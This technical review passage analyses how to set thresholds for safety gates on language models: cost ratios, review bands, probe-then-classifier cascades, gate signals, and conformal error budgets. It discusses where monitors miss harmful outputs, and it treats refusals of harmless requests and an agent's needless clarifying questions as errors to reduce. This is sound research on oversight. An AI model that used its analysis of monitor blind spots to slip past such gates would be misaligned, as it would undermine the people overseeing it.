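CAST's refusal rates give a rough estimate of e. On Danube 3, the always-on vector stopped about 57% of the replies to harmful prompts that would otherwise have gone through, which raises the threshold from 0.0099 to 0.017 with the same costs as before. On Hermes 2 Pro, e is about 0.98 and the threshold barely changes. On Llama 3.1 8B, Xiros and colleagues found that steering had no effect on the output, so e is zero, the threshold is 1, and the gate should never open.

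F is harder to estimate, because a refusal that ruins a mathematics answer does more harm than a slight change of tone. Kramár and colleagues dealt with this when choosing thresholds by giving the false alarm rate a weight of 50 on ordinary requests but only 2 on harmless security questions. They gave the miss rate on attacks a weight of 5.

These weights look as if a false alarm were ten times as bad as a missed attack. But they apply to error *rates*, and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. If a share π of requests are attacks, the average cost per request is

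πM × (miss rate) + (1 − π)F × (false alarm rate)

Weights of 5 and 50 therefore imply M/F = (1 − π)/(10π). M is about 100 times F at one attack per thousand requests, which matches the example above, and about ten times F at one per hundred. Anyone who copies the weights to a service with a different share of attacks also changes the implied ratio of M to F.

### Adding review

Besides acting or releasing the output, the gate can hold it and send it to a reviewer, either a person or a more expensive model. Suppose the reviewer is always right and each review adds a loss of r, which includes the delay to the user. With M = 100, F = 1 and r = 0.3, the expected losses are as follows, with the lowest in bold.

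| Probability of harm | Abstain | Act | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | **0.1** | 0.999 | 0.3 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.99 | **0.3** |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0.5 | **0.3** |
| 0.9 | 90 | **0.1** | 0.3 |

Abstaining and reviewing cost the same when 100p = 0.3, and acting and reviewing cost the same when 1 − p = 0.3. The gate should therefore abstain below 0.003, send the case to review between 0.003 and 0.7, and act above 0.7. In general the two boundaries are

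r/M and 1 − r/F

Setting both M and F to 1 turns these boundaries into c and 1 − c, which is Chow's rule. Review is therefore the safety gate's real equivalent of rejection. The band is lopsided because a miss is so much worse than a false intervention, and it vanishes if the loss from a review, r, exceeds FM/(F + M), which is 0.99 here. If the intervention itself sometimes fails, the upper boundary stays the same but the lower one rises to r/(eM), because finding a harmful output is less useful when the system can't reliably stop it.

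Few requests may fall in the band from 0.003 to 0.7, even though it covers most of the probability range. If one request in a thousand leads to harm and the probabilities are well calibrated, they must average 0.001, so at most a third of requests can score 0.003 or more. A sharp probe would give far fewer requests scores that high. Human reviewers on a large service could not handle a third of all requests, which is one reason to use a model for most of the reviewing.

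### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Mozannar and Sontag studied systems that can hand a case to an expert who is sometimes wrong. If all errors count equally and deferring carries no penalty, the best rule is to defer when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right about that particular input. The expert's average accuracy isn't enough to decide this. A general content moderator may be better than a probe at recognising abuse but worse at judging exploit code, so the gate should send that moderator the possible abuse cases and leave the exploit code to the probe.

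To learn such a rule, a developer needs examples that record both the true label y and the expert's answer m. Mozannar and Sontag add one extra output, "defer", to the classifier's usual labels and train it to minimise

−log q(y) − 1[m = y] log q(defer)

where q gives each output a probability and 1[m = y] is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains and training pushes the classifier towards the true label. When the expert was right, training also rewards deferring. They proved that the minimum of this loss, over all possible functions, gives the optimal rule. They also recommend training the classifier and the deferral rule together, because a small classifier can then specialise in the cases that the expert gets wrong. A linear probe has little capacity to spare, so this advice seems particularly relevant to it.

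For a safety gate, some errors are worse than others, and asking for a review adds a loss of its own. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) accounts for both with a weighted loss for the expert's errors plus a fixed penalty for deferring. In the present example, if the reviewer clears a share u of harmful outputs but never flags a harmless one, the expected loss from a review is r + puM. The gate should then abstain when p is below r/((1 − u)M) and act when p is above (F − r)/(F + uM).

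| Harmful outputs the reviewer misses | Abstain below | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.0030 | 0.70 |
| 1% | 0.0030 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 0.0032 | 0.12 |
| 30% | 0.0043 | 0.023 |

If the reviewer misses just 1% of harmful outputs, the upper boundary of the review band falls by half. At a 30% miss rate, the band almost disappears. An output with a 10% chance of being harmful would then have an expected loss of 3.3 under review, 3 of it from the reviewer's misses, against 0.9 for acting straight away. Once the reviewer misses about 70%, review never has the lowest expected loss. Judging harmless outputs harmful matters less at these settings. If the reviewer who misses 5% also judges 10% of harmless outputs harmful, the band runs from 0.0042 to 0.10.

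An operator who objects to a gate that intervenes on everything with a 2.3% chance of harm probably doesn't believe that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false intervention, and should revise the ratio. The table shows that sending cases to a human is a poor default for serious harms unless someone has measured how often the human catches them.

Work on learning to defer usually treats the expert's performance as fixed, but human reviewers get worse as the queue grows. One way to keep the queue short is to raise r until the band contains only as many cases as reviewers can handle. The band runs from 0.006 to 0.4 at r = 0.6, and from 0.009 to 0.1 at r = 0.9. It narrows around 0.0099, the threshold without review, because acting and abstaining are equally bad there and a correct answer is worth most. Sorting the queue by probability of harm, highest first, would therefore waste reviewers' time.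 At the original value of r, reviewing an output with p = 0.6 saves only 0.1 compared with acting on it, while reviewing one with p = 0.01 saves 0.69.

The operator must also decide what happens if no reviewer answers in time. If the system releases the output, each expired case counts as a dismissal. A perfect reviewer who fails to reach one case in five then has u = 0.2, and the upper boundary falls from 0.7 to about 0.03. If the system blocks the output instead, each expired case with an acceptable output becomes a false intervention.

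### One threshold for four actions

*Taming Variability* (Pang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a single mechanism, called a conformal actuator, for all these choices. It scores a language model's answer and then releases it, abstains by withholding it, regenerates it or escalates it. Abstaining in this sense is closer to refusing to answer than to leaving an intervention off.

The gate releases an answer y if its score Q(y) is at least λ. During calibration, each answer also has a severity m(y) between 0 and 1, which measures how far it is from the reference answers. The loss is m(y) if the gate releases the answer and 0 if it doesn't. Conformal risk control then picks the lowest λ that keeps the average loss, plus a small correction for sample size, at or below a limit α. Only the severity requires reference answers, so the gate can run on new questions without them.

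Pang and colleagues tried two scores on four question-answering datasets. One measures how closely an answer agrees with other answers sampled for the same question, and the other is a grade from a second language model. At α = 0.20 with the agreement score, shipped answers had an average severity 86.0% lower than unshipped ones. With the grade, it was 46.5% lower. With the same grade and a fixed, uncalibrated threshold, it was 9.0% lower.

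These results cover only whether an answer is shipped. A single threshold can't also determine whether an unshipped answer should be regenerated, withheld or escalated. That choice needs a separate rule, which the experiments don't test. The loss also doesn't penalize holding an answer back, so a system that never ships anything has a loss of zero.

The budget is also looser than it may appear, because it limits the severity averaged over *all* answers and counts unshipped ones as zero. Geifman and El-Yaniv instead limit the error rate among accepted cases. With α = 0.05, a system that ships one answer in ten can stay within budget even if its shipped answers have an average severity of 0.5. A developer who wants separate zones for releasing, reviewing and blocking needs at least two thresholds and a cost for each action.

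### Cheap probes in front of costly classifiers

Kramár and colleagues built a gate that applies two thresholds to the score of a probe for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. The system clears requests that score below the lower threshold and flags those that score above the upper one. Gemini 2.5 Flash reads and decides the cases that fall between them. They report that such a cascade can have a lower weighted error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, and that passing about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone. The error bars are wide and mostly overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

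They first tried a band that extended equally far on either side of the probe's usual threshold, but consider it worse than choosing the two boundaries separately, as we would expect when one kind of error does more harm than the other. They also found that passing too many requests to Flash raised the error, because on some requests Flash is less likely than the probe to be right. On short, harmless security questions, Flash raised false alarms 14.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the probe they selected.

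In Anthropic's system in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a linear probe scores every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and passes anything above a threshold to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe can't block an exchange alone, however high its score. The final score is a weighted average of the two, with 55% of the weight on the probe. It includes the probe's score because the probe tends to make different mistakes from the classifier, and in tests the pair let fewer attacks through than either did separately.

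The researchers ran this system on production traffic for a month in a shadow deployment, which scores real exchanges without interfering with them. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. So the second stage cleared roughly 109 of every 110 exchanges the probe flagged. The probe would have been unusable at that threshold if it had blocked exchanges by itself.

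It is acceptable as a first stage because a false alarm there only triggers one run of the classifier. In the worked example, after adding a perfect reviewer whose use counts as a loss of 0.3, the gate stopped abstaining at 0.003 instead of 0.0099. A smaller loss would lower that point further. Anthropic's researchers followed the same logic in an earlier version with two external classifiers, setting the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of known attacks.

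In that earlier version, a small classifier read every exchange and passed about 10% to a classifier that used three times as much compute. With the small classifier's compute set to 1, the total was 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3 per exchange, 77% of it for the first stage. A probe uses almost no compute, so using one as the first stage reduces the total to 0.055 × 3 = 0.165. This is about an eighth of 1.3, consistent with the reported eightfold saving. The reported saving compared with running a single full classifier on every exchange is about fortyfold.

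It is less certain that the system that uses less compute is also safer. People paid to attack it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, compared with two in 226,000 for the single full classifier. These counts are too small to rank the two systems, but there is no sign that the probe weakened the defence. The system with the probe refused slightly more often (0.050%) than the version with two external classifiers (0.036%).

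Other developers use similar arrangements. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI screens all traffic to GPT-5's thinking models for biological misuse with a fast classifier that detects the topic, followed by a reasoning model that determines whether the user may see the response. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, and it also recommends probes as a first line of defence.

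A cascade whose second stage reviews only the cases flagged by the first can't catch what the first stage misses. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) calls this confirmation, because the system acts only if both stages flag a case. In screening, the second stage examines the cases that the first did *not* flag, and the system acts if either stage flags a case. Screening can catch the first stage's misses, but the second stage has to process most of the traffic. The paper describes an earlier implementation that counted only the second-stage runs needed for confirmation but scored detections as if either stage could raise the alarm. A cascade evaluated this way appears to catch many cases with few second-stage runs, but no real system could match that result.

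*Escalate or Close* (2026) measured how much is lost when a first stage misses attacks against websites. The data are web requests rather than language model output, but the structure is the same. Working alone, a model called Jev escalated 99% of path traversal attacks, which try to reach files outside the permitted folders and had been left out of the training data. When a simple model based on short character or word sequences first chose the most suspicious 20% of traffic for Jev to read, the figure fell to 19%. With a stronger language model as the first stage, it was 79%.

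A set of handwritten rules did better as a first stage, escalating at least 89% of the attacks in every held-out family. But the cascade with these rules caught 73% of recent real exploits, compared with 98% for Jev alone, and only 29% of attacks that bypass a login. The rules gave 80% of those login attacks a score of zero, the same as most harmless traffic, so lowering the first threshold would not have helped without sending nearly everything to Jev.

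## Choosing the signal the gate reads

A steering gate's threshold can only separate inputs that its score already separates. Researchers have tried scores that measure how harmful a prompt's content looks, how strongly the model leans towards refusing it, how likely harm is according to a trained probe, and how the model would respond to being steered. The score should predict whether the unmodified output would be harmful, but most of these scores measure something else.

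### Harmful content and the leaning towards refusal

CAST's condition vector and Latent Guard's prototypes measure content, because both come from comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. Kwon and colleagues built ALTSTEER's gate from a different comparison. They took only harmful prompts, split them into those the model refused and those it answered, and subtracted the second group's average activation from the first's. Harmful subject matter largely cancels out, and the difference points from compliance towards refusal. The score is the average cosine similarity between this direction, v, and the activation h of the prompt's last token, over all L layers:

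s(x) = (1/L) Σ cos(hₗ(x), vₗ)

The gate opens when s(x) is above zero. Kwon and colleagues compared this gate with gates that read only the last layer or only the steered layer.

| Model and gate | Recall | Precision | F1 | Harmless prompts steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, all layers | 0.765 | 0.959 | 0.851 | 2.1% |
| last layer | 0.888 | 0.866 | 0.877 | 8.9% |
| single layer | 0.904 | 0.743 | 0.816 | 20.3% |
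| Qwen2.5-7B, all layers | 0.806 | 0.989 | 0.888 | 0.6% |
| last layer | 0.854 | 0.968 | 0.907 | 1.8% |
| single layer | 1.000 | 0.394 | 0.565 | about 100% |

The false intervention rates in the last column follow from the other columns. The single-layer gate on Qwen opened on practically every prompt, so its precision of 0.394 is also about the share of harmful prompts in the test. We can use that share to convert precision into a false intervention rate.

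Kwon and colleagues chose the all-layer gate because most deployed prompts are harmless, although the last-layer gate has the higher F1 on both models. The cost rule supports their choice only when harmful prompts are rare enough. The expected losses below are for Llama, measured in false interventions per prompt, and again assume that a miss is 100 times as bad as a false intervention and that steering always works. With one harmful prompt in a thousand, the all-layer gate's loss is 0.045 and the last-layer gate's is 0.100, which is no better than never intervening. With one in a hundred, the last-layer gate has the lower loss, at 0.20 against 0.26.

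Zero looks like a natural threshold for a cosine, and it gave the best F1 of the five values tried on each model. On Qwen, though, raising the threshold to 0.1 cuts recall from 0.806 to 0.593, and lowering it to −0.1 cuts precision from 0.989 to 0.411, so the threshold is worth checking again before using this gate on another model.

An operator who wants to stop harmful replies has a more basic problem. The direction separates harmful prompts that the model refuses from those it answers, so the score tends to be low on the prompts the operator most needs to catch. ALTSTEER's results fit this. Weighted over the four harmful test sets, Llama refused 85.0% of prompts without steering and 84.0% with it, while the share of replies offering an alternative or an explanation rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. The gate therefore suits ALTSTEER's main purpose of making curt refusals more useful, but it is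 a poor choice for catching harmful requests that the model is about to fulfil.

### Reading the request and the behaviour together

A gate can avoid this problem by combining a signal about the request with a signal about what the model is going to do. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) did this in *Human Interventions as Labels* for a milder fault, asking needless clarifying questions. The agent gets a one-line instruction and a workspace of three items. Each instruction appears with two different sets of items and identical wording, so only the items determine whether it is ambiguous.

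One probe is trained to detect whether the request is ambiguous, and another to predict whether the agent is about to ask a question. The gate opens only if the first probe classifies the request as clear and the second predicts a question. The intervention then changes the activation once, at the last token of the prompt, and makes no changes during the reply.

In three runs on Qwen2.5-3B, this reduced failures per 200 scenarios from 91, 86 and 95 to 24, 17 and 16. The agent lost only two to four of about 93 legitimate questions per run. Telling it in the prompt not to ask unnecessary questions made the results worse in every run.

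Zavattari and colleagues also kept the gate fixed and changed the steering direction. They compared the behaviour probe's direction with a "style" direction, taken from the difference between telling the model always to ask and telling it never to ask. The style direction had no effect on Qwen2.5-3B, but on gemma-2-2b it reduced a simulated overseer's workload by 89%, compared with 63% for the behaviour direction. They conclude that selectivity comes from the gate and that the best direction depends on the model.

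The gate reads the activation before anything changes it, so it opens on the same inputs whichever direction follows. Part of the result is therefore true by construction, but it still gives developers a sensible order of work, building the gate first and then trying several directions on each model.

Either probe alone would have made a worse gate. In four of the five model families studied, the ambiguity probe classed requests that drew needless questions as clear, almost as firmly as the requests the agent simply carried out. Because the agent asked even when it had the information, a signal about the request alone could not predict needless questions. A signal about the behaviour alone would have suppressed legitimate questions too. In the fifth family, Phi-4, the requests that drew needless questions were much nearer the ambiguity probe's boundary, which would make the combined gate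 less reliable there.

For harmful requests, the equivalent gate would open when the content looks harmful and the model does not lean towards refusal. Kwon and colleagues compared such signals only one at a time. Combining them would avoid intervening on requests that the model already refuses, but it would miss a case whenever either signal was wrong.

### Measuring the response to a small push

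Instead of asking whether an input needs steering, the energy gate asks how the model would react to it. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Adapter Representation Interventions via Energy Calibration*, run the model on the prompt twice, once normally and once with a small change to the activation at one layer. They measure how far apart the two runs are at that layer and every later one, and take the median:

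E(x) = median over layers m of ‖h′ₘ(x) − hₘ(x)‖

The method applies the full intervention if E(x) reaches a threshold and otherwise leaves the model unmodified. A small trained module supplies the test push. It is trained on the same task as the intervention, with a penalty for pushes in directions where that task's activations hardly vary.

The gate opens when E is high, meaning that a small push has a large effect on later layers. Yu and colleagues describe E as a proxy for whether the full intervention is likely to behave stably, but "responsiveness" seems a better name. A high E doesn't show that an input needs steering.

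The gate protects general ability well. On Llama-3-8B, the intervention without the gate raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 28.7% to 65.2%, but lowered MMLU accuracy from 65.9% to 57.5%. With the gate, accuracy was 61.8% on TruthfulQA and 66.6% on MMLU. A threshold set on separate control data also worked on GSM8K, where accuracy stayed between 74.5% and 77.4% across four settings, compared with 77.4% without steering. The evidence on safety is much weaker, because the whole method raised the refusal rate on harmful prompts only from 0.851 to 0.866.

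Anyone implementing this gate should also check its threshold formula. Yu and colleagues want the gate to reject a share ρ (usually 0.9) of the inputs that should be left alone, but they set the threshold at the (1 − ρ) quantile of those inputs' energies. The gate opens above the threshold, so at ρ = 0.9 it would let 90% of them through. Setting the threshold at the ρ quantile would reject 90% of them, as intended.

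### Ranking inputs and estimating probabilities

A trained probe usually returns a number between 0 and 1. This score can rank harmful inputs above harmless ones without being an accurate probability of harm. The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing. A score is calibrated if each value matches the fraction of inputs receiving it that are harmful, so about a fifth of the inputs that score 0.2 should be harmful.

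Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the departure from this. We sort the predictions into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average prediction with the actual share of harmful cases in each:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) |p_b − y_b|

Here n_b is the number of examples in bin b, n is the total number of examples, p_b is the average prediction in the bin, and y_b is the share of examples in the bin that are actually harmful.

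AUROC and ECE can't replace each other. A probe that gives 0.6 to every harmful input and 0.4 to every harmless one has a perfect AUROC but an ECE of 0.4. If one request in a thousand is harmful, giving every request a score of 0.001 produces an ECE of zero but doesn't separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

The cost rule needs real probabilities that are accurate near the threshold, which is 0.0099 at the same cost ratio. A low ECE doesn't ensure this. Suppose 5% of requests score 0.005, but 2% of those requests lead to harm. The gate wrongly abstains on that whole group, yet the group adds only 0.00075 to the ECE.

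The mix of training data matters even more. A probe trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples gives probabilities for a world in which half of all requests are harmful. To correct a score q for a deployment where the share is π, we multiply the odds:

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × π/(1 − π)

This assumes that harmful requests resemble the harmful training examples and harmless requests the harmless ones. If one request in a thousand is harmful, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a 0.0089 probability of harm. This is below the 0.0099 threshold, so the gate should abstain. The equivalent threshold on the raw score is about 0.909. A developer who applied 0.0099 directly to the raw score would open the gate on many harmless requests.

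Conformal thresholds are computed from the scores of labelled examples, and those scores don't have to be probabilities. If we replace every score with its square root, the threshold changes in the same way and the gate makes the same decisions. The guarantee holds even for a bad score, but the gate then makes more of whichever error the guarantee doesn't limit, either needless interventions or missed ones.

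DSAS falls between these cases. Even if its classifier is as well calibrated as Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues report, a 70% probability of toxicity is no particular reason to apply 70% of the full steering strength. Multiplying every gate value by the same constant has the same effect as changing λ, which they tune anyway. But the gate's values on harmless tokens must be small relative to its values on toxic ones. Ranking the tokens correctly doesn't guarantee this, since values of 0.51 on toxic tokens and 0.49 on harmless ones would steer both almost equally. Calibration on whole sentences is also weak evidence of calibration on single tokens.

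### A separate gate for each neuron

CAST and DSAS decide when to steer, and then change every number in the activation. *GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) also decides which of these numbers, here called neurons, to change. It first discards neurons whose values don't clearly differ between undesired and desired text. With 700 examples of each, a neuron stays only if its AUROC is below about 0.39 or above about 0.61. This filtering happens once, before deployment.

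The second gate runs at every generation step. For each neuron, Fereidouni and colleagues fit one bell curve to its values on undesired text and another to its values on desired text. From the heights of the two curves at the current value, f_u and f_d, Bayes' theorem gives the probability that the value comes from undesired text:

P = πf_u / (πf_u + (1 − π)f_d)

They set π, the prior probability of undesired text, to one half, so it cancels and the gate steers a neuron whenever f_u is larger than f_d.

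The gates improved both base methods in the main toxicity tests. On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.52% with DSAS, and 0.48% with DSAS and GAPS together. Each steered figure is the lowest achieved while perplexity rose by no more than 5% and MMLU fell by no more than 3%. On Qwen-3 1.7B, the rates were 4.06% with DSAS and 2.32% with both. The second gate accounts for most of the gain, and it beat the first in seven of eight comparisons.

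Fereidouni and colleagues recognise that equal priors may be wrong for a deployment with mostly harmless traffic, and suggest a lower π. But lowering π to match the actual rate of harmful traffic would make the method largely ineffective. With π at 0.01, f_u has to be more than 99 times f_d for the gate to steer. For a neuron with an AUROC of 0.61 and two bell curves of equal width, the means are only 0.4 standard deviations apart. The ratio reaches 99 about 11.6 standard deviations beyond the midpoint, so the gate would never steer that neuron.

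A better choice of π is the outer gate's precision, which is the share of undesired contexts among those on which it has opened. If that is about 0.5, equal priors are reasonable. Even then, GAPS can't correct a bad outer gate's mistakes. On harmless text, the neuron in this example falls on the undesired side about 42% of the time, so a wrongly opened outer gate still pushes many neurons.

### Whether internal signals add anything

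A probe on the activations needs access to the model's internals, and it may only repeat what is plain from the prompt or the output. Erramilli (2026), in *ObserverBench*, proposes four checks before anyone claims that an internal signal helps:

1. Test whether the model's output already suffices, using its probabilities for the possible answers instead of one sampled answer.
2. Train a classifier on the input text with the same labels, and see whether it matches the probe.
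3. Measure the signal again without asking the model for a verdict, in case the question itself creates it.
4. Test the frozen scores at the expected attack rate, review budget, user groups and costs.

A probe on a model's activations failed the first check on a task about permissions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to determine whether a requested operation, such as deleting a file, fell within the access a user had granted. Half of the requests were unauthorised, and the controller could block 10% and escalate another 10%. The probe had an AUROC of 1.000, but its average loss of 3.334 was worse than the 3.176 of a score that ignored permissions. It used the limited blocks and escalations on minor violations while some serious ones went through. Multiplying the probe's score by the severity of the operation lowered its AUROC to 0.954 and its loss to 2.155. Multiplying the model's own output scores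 by severity, which required no probe, gave a loss of 1.744, almost equal to the 1.740 of a perfect score.

The probe separated authorised from unauthorised requests perfectly within every group, but its scale also shifted between groups, so unauthorised requests scored higher in some groups than in others. In the group with both an unfamiliar operation and an unfamiliar format, the severity-weighted probe caught 29.2% of unauthorised requests, compared with 69.8% for the output scores. AUROC within a group cannot show this shift, because it depends only on how requests rank within that group.

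Activations did help on a second task, finding planted backdoors in code. Erramilli simulated populations with about 15 attacks among 1,488 programs and a budget to audit 2% of them. The table shows the average number of attacks missed.

| Signal | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation, no verdict requested | 2.65 | 4.95 | 6.60 |
| Activation, verdict requested | 3.94 | 2.18 | 1.98 |
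| Classifier trained on the text | 9.05 | 9.05 | 9.05 |
| Classifier trained on output scores | 9.15 | 4.42 | 5.12 |
| Basic request for a suspicion score | 11.85 | 14.93 | 12.22 |

The best activation signal beats the alternatives on every model, but which signal is best differs even between two versions of Qwen. AUROC is a poor guide here too, because with such a small budget only the order at the top of the list matters. On Qwen3.5, the basic request had a slightly higher AUROC than the text classifier (0.876 against 0.868) but missed three more attacks. These attackers did not know about the monitor or adapt to it.

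*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with specialised text monitors on replies from Qwen2.5-32B. The text monitors ranked complete replies slightly better, with AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996, against 0.982 for the best probe. The gap in false positives was much larger once a threshold was set. With a threshold chosen to flag 5% of safe calibration replies, the best probe flagged 19.0% of safe test replies and caught 98.6% of harmful ones. Qwen3Guard, a ready-made text monitor, flagged 5.6% and caught 96.8%. All four probes tested flagged safe test replies at a rate at least twice the 5% target.

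The main advantage of probes is that they need little computation. Qwen3Guard used about 760,000 times as much additional computation as a probe that averages recent tokens. When both monitored replies as the model wrote them, the probe caught 91.3% of harmful replies and flagged 1.7% of safe ones, while Qwen3Guard caught 94.8% and flagged 5.8%. A service that can't run a second model on every reply loses fairly little by using the probe.

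Guan and colleagues also tested whether such alarms could repair a model whose safety training had worn off. They trained Qwen2.5-14B on pairs of preferred and rejected replies to make it safer, then fine-tuned it on harmless instructions, after which half of the attacks succeeded. Replacing every flagged reply with a refusal cut that to 4.2%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 10.8% to 12.4%. However, the probe read the activations of the separate 32-billion-parameter model, which had to process each reply after it was finished. This removes the probe's large compute advantage over text monitors, which also reduced successful attacks when their alarms triggered the same refusal.

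## Setting the threshold to an error budget

An error budget is the highest error rate an operator will accept, such as a gate opening on one harmless request in a hundred. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s, can keep a gate within such a budget, which CAST's grid search can't do. It uses the budget and a set of labelled examples to set a threshold with a proved bound on the error rate. The bound applies to a gate that makes one decision per input, since a gate that checks every token has many more chances to open by mistake. It also assumes that the inputs in use come from the same source as the labelled examples.

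### A threshold from ranks

The simplest version is split conformal prediction, which sets the threshold using labelled examples held out from the score's training data. An input counts as safe if the model's unmodified output would be acceptable. The operator collects a calibration set of n safe inputs and computes the gate's score for each, in order to find a threshold that a new safe input's score will rarely exceed.

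The proof assumes that the n calibration inputs and the new input are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the n + 1 inputs is equally likely. Independent draws from the same source are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores.

Take n = 99 and put the threshold at the fifth-highest calibration score, so that four calibration inputs open the gate. A new safe input opens it only if its score is among the top five of the 100. The chance of that is 5/100. In general, if k of the n safe examples open the gate, the chance that a new one does is at most

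(k + 1)/(n + 1)

To stay within a budget α, the operator chooses the lowest threshold at which this fraction is no more than α. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the gate may open on at most four examples. Tied scores don't break the budget, because the gate opens only when a score is strictly above the threshold, so ties can only make it open less often.

This argument holds whatever the score measures. A random score would still open the gate on 5% of safe inputs, but it would also open it on only 5% of harmful ones. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) applies the rule to a ready-made classifier for toxic comments on Wikipedia's talk pages. With a budget that allowed it to flag 10% of harmless comments, it flagged 70% of the toxic ones.

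The rank argument fails if the calibration examples also trained the score. A trained score usually separates its training examples better than new ones, so safe training examples tend to score lower than new safe examples, and a threshold set on them ends up too low. Lee and colleagues set CAST's threshold on the same prompts that produced its condition vector, so the rank argument would not apply even if they had used an error budget instead of F1.

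Smaller budgets require larger calibration sets. Even if none of the n safe examples opens the gate, the fraction is 1/(n + 1), so a budget of 1% requires at least 99 safe examples and a budget of 0.1% requires at least 999. With fewer, no threshold among the calibration scores meets the budget, and the guarantee holds only if the gate stays shut on every input.

### False interventions of different sizes

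The rank rule counts every false intervention equally, although some do much more damage than others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the rule to losses of any size up to a maximum B. The operator picks the lowest threshold at which

(ℓ₁ + … + ℓₙ + B)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where ℓᵢ is the loss on calibration example i at that threshold. The extra B stands for the new input, whose loss is unknown and so has to count as the worst possible. If every false intervention has a loss of 1, the formula reduces to (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

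Suppose a ruined answer counts as a loss of 1 and a slightly worse one as 0.2. With 99 examples and α = 0.05, the total calibration loss may not exceed 4. That allows four ruined answers, twenty slightly worse ones, or two ruined and ten slightly worse. Pang and colleagues used this method to limit the average severity of errors in a language model's released answers.

The proof requires that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss on any example. False interventions meet this condition, since raising the threshold can prevent an intervention on a safe input but never cause one. A loss that combines false and missed interventions fails it, because raising the threshold turns some correct interventions into misses. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever budget the operator chose.

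One repair is to replace each example's loss at a threshold with its worst loss at that threshold or any higher one. This restores the guarantee but is useful only if the loss was already almost monotone. It is useless for the combined cost because a high enough threshold misses every harmful input, so after the repair each harmful example carries the full cost of a miss at every threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) also describes a repair that corrects only the average loss curve, but that version compares the curve with α directly, without correcting for sample size. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) traces the guarantee to stability, which roughly means that one extra example hardly changes the chosen threshold. Monotone losses are one way to get stability.

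### Nearly half of the gates exceed the budget

The 5% in the worked example is an average over two sources of chance, the new input and the calibration set. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states this explicitly in the theorem. But an operator has only one calibration set and needs to know how the resulting gate will behave.

If many operators each collect 99 safe examples and set a threshold that lets four of them open the gate, some will happen to draw unusually low scores and set their thresholds too low. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that if the scores have no ties, the gates' actual false intervention rates follow a Beta(5, 95) distribution. The mean rate is exactly 5%, but about 44% of the gates have a rate above 5%, and one in twenty has a rate above 9%.

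A larger calibration set makes the overshoot smaller but not less frequent. With 999 examples, 90% of gates have a true rate between about 3.9% and 6.2%, but 48% of all gates still exceed 5%. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 examples for most purposes, which is sensible if an overshoot of one percentage point is tolerable.

Angelopoulos and colleagues used conformal risk control, calibrated on 1,000 images, to set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a medical image model missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the model missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 points, so many individual splits exceeded the limit.

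Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, tested the common practice of choosing the lowest threshold that misclassifies no more than 5% of the available safe examples. Across 1,000 simulated datasets, only about half of the resulting classifiers had a true error rate below 5%. Estimating the rate by cross-validation, which averages over several subsets of the data, did no better.

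### Paying for confidence

An operator can ask for a stronger guarantee, that the gate's true rate of false interventions is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the allowed chance of drawing a misleading calibration set. Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, get this guarantee by computing an upper confidence bound on the error rate at each threshold. They then choose the threshold that allows the most interventions, provided the bound is below α at that threshold and at every more cautious one.

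When each example either opens the gate or doesn't, they recommend the exact binomial bound. This is the rate p at which seeing k or fewer openings among n safe examples would have a probability of just δ:

Σ C(n, i) pⁱ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ, summed over i = 0, …, k

For 4 openings in 99 and δ = 0.05, the solution is about 9%, which matches the one gate in twenty above. Hoeffding's inequality, a cruder formula, adds √(log(1/δ)/(2n)) to the observed rate and gives about 16%, so the choice of bound matters a good deal when the calibration set is small.

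For each of the two promises, the table shows the largest number of safe calibration examples that may open the gate. A dash means that no number is small enough.

| Safe examples | 5% budget, on average | 5% budget, 95% confidence | 1% budget, on average | 1% budget, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 2 | 0 | – | – |
| 99 | 4 | 1 | 0 | – |
| 299 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
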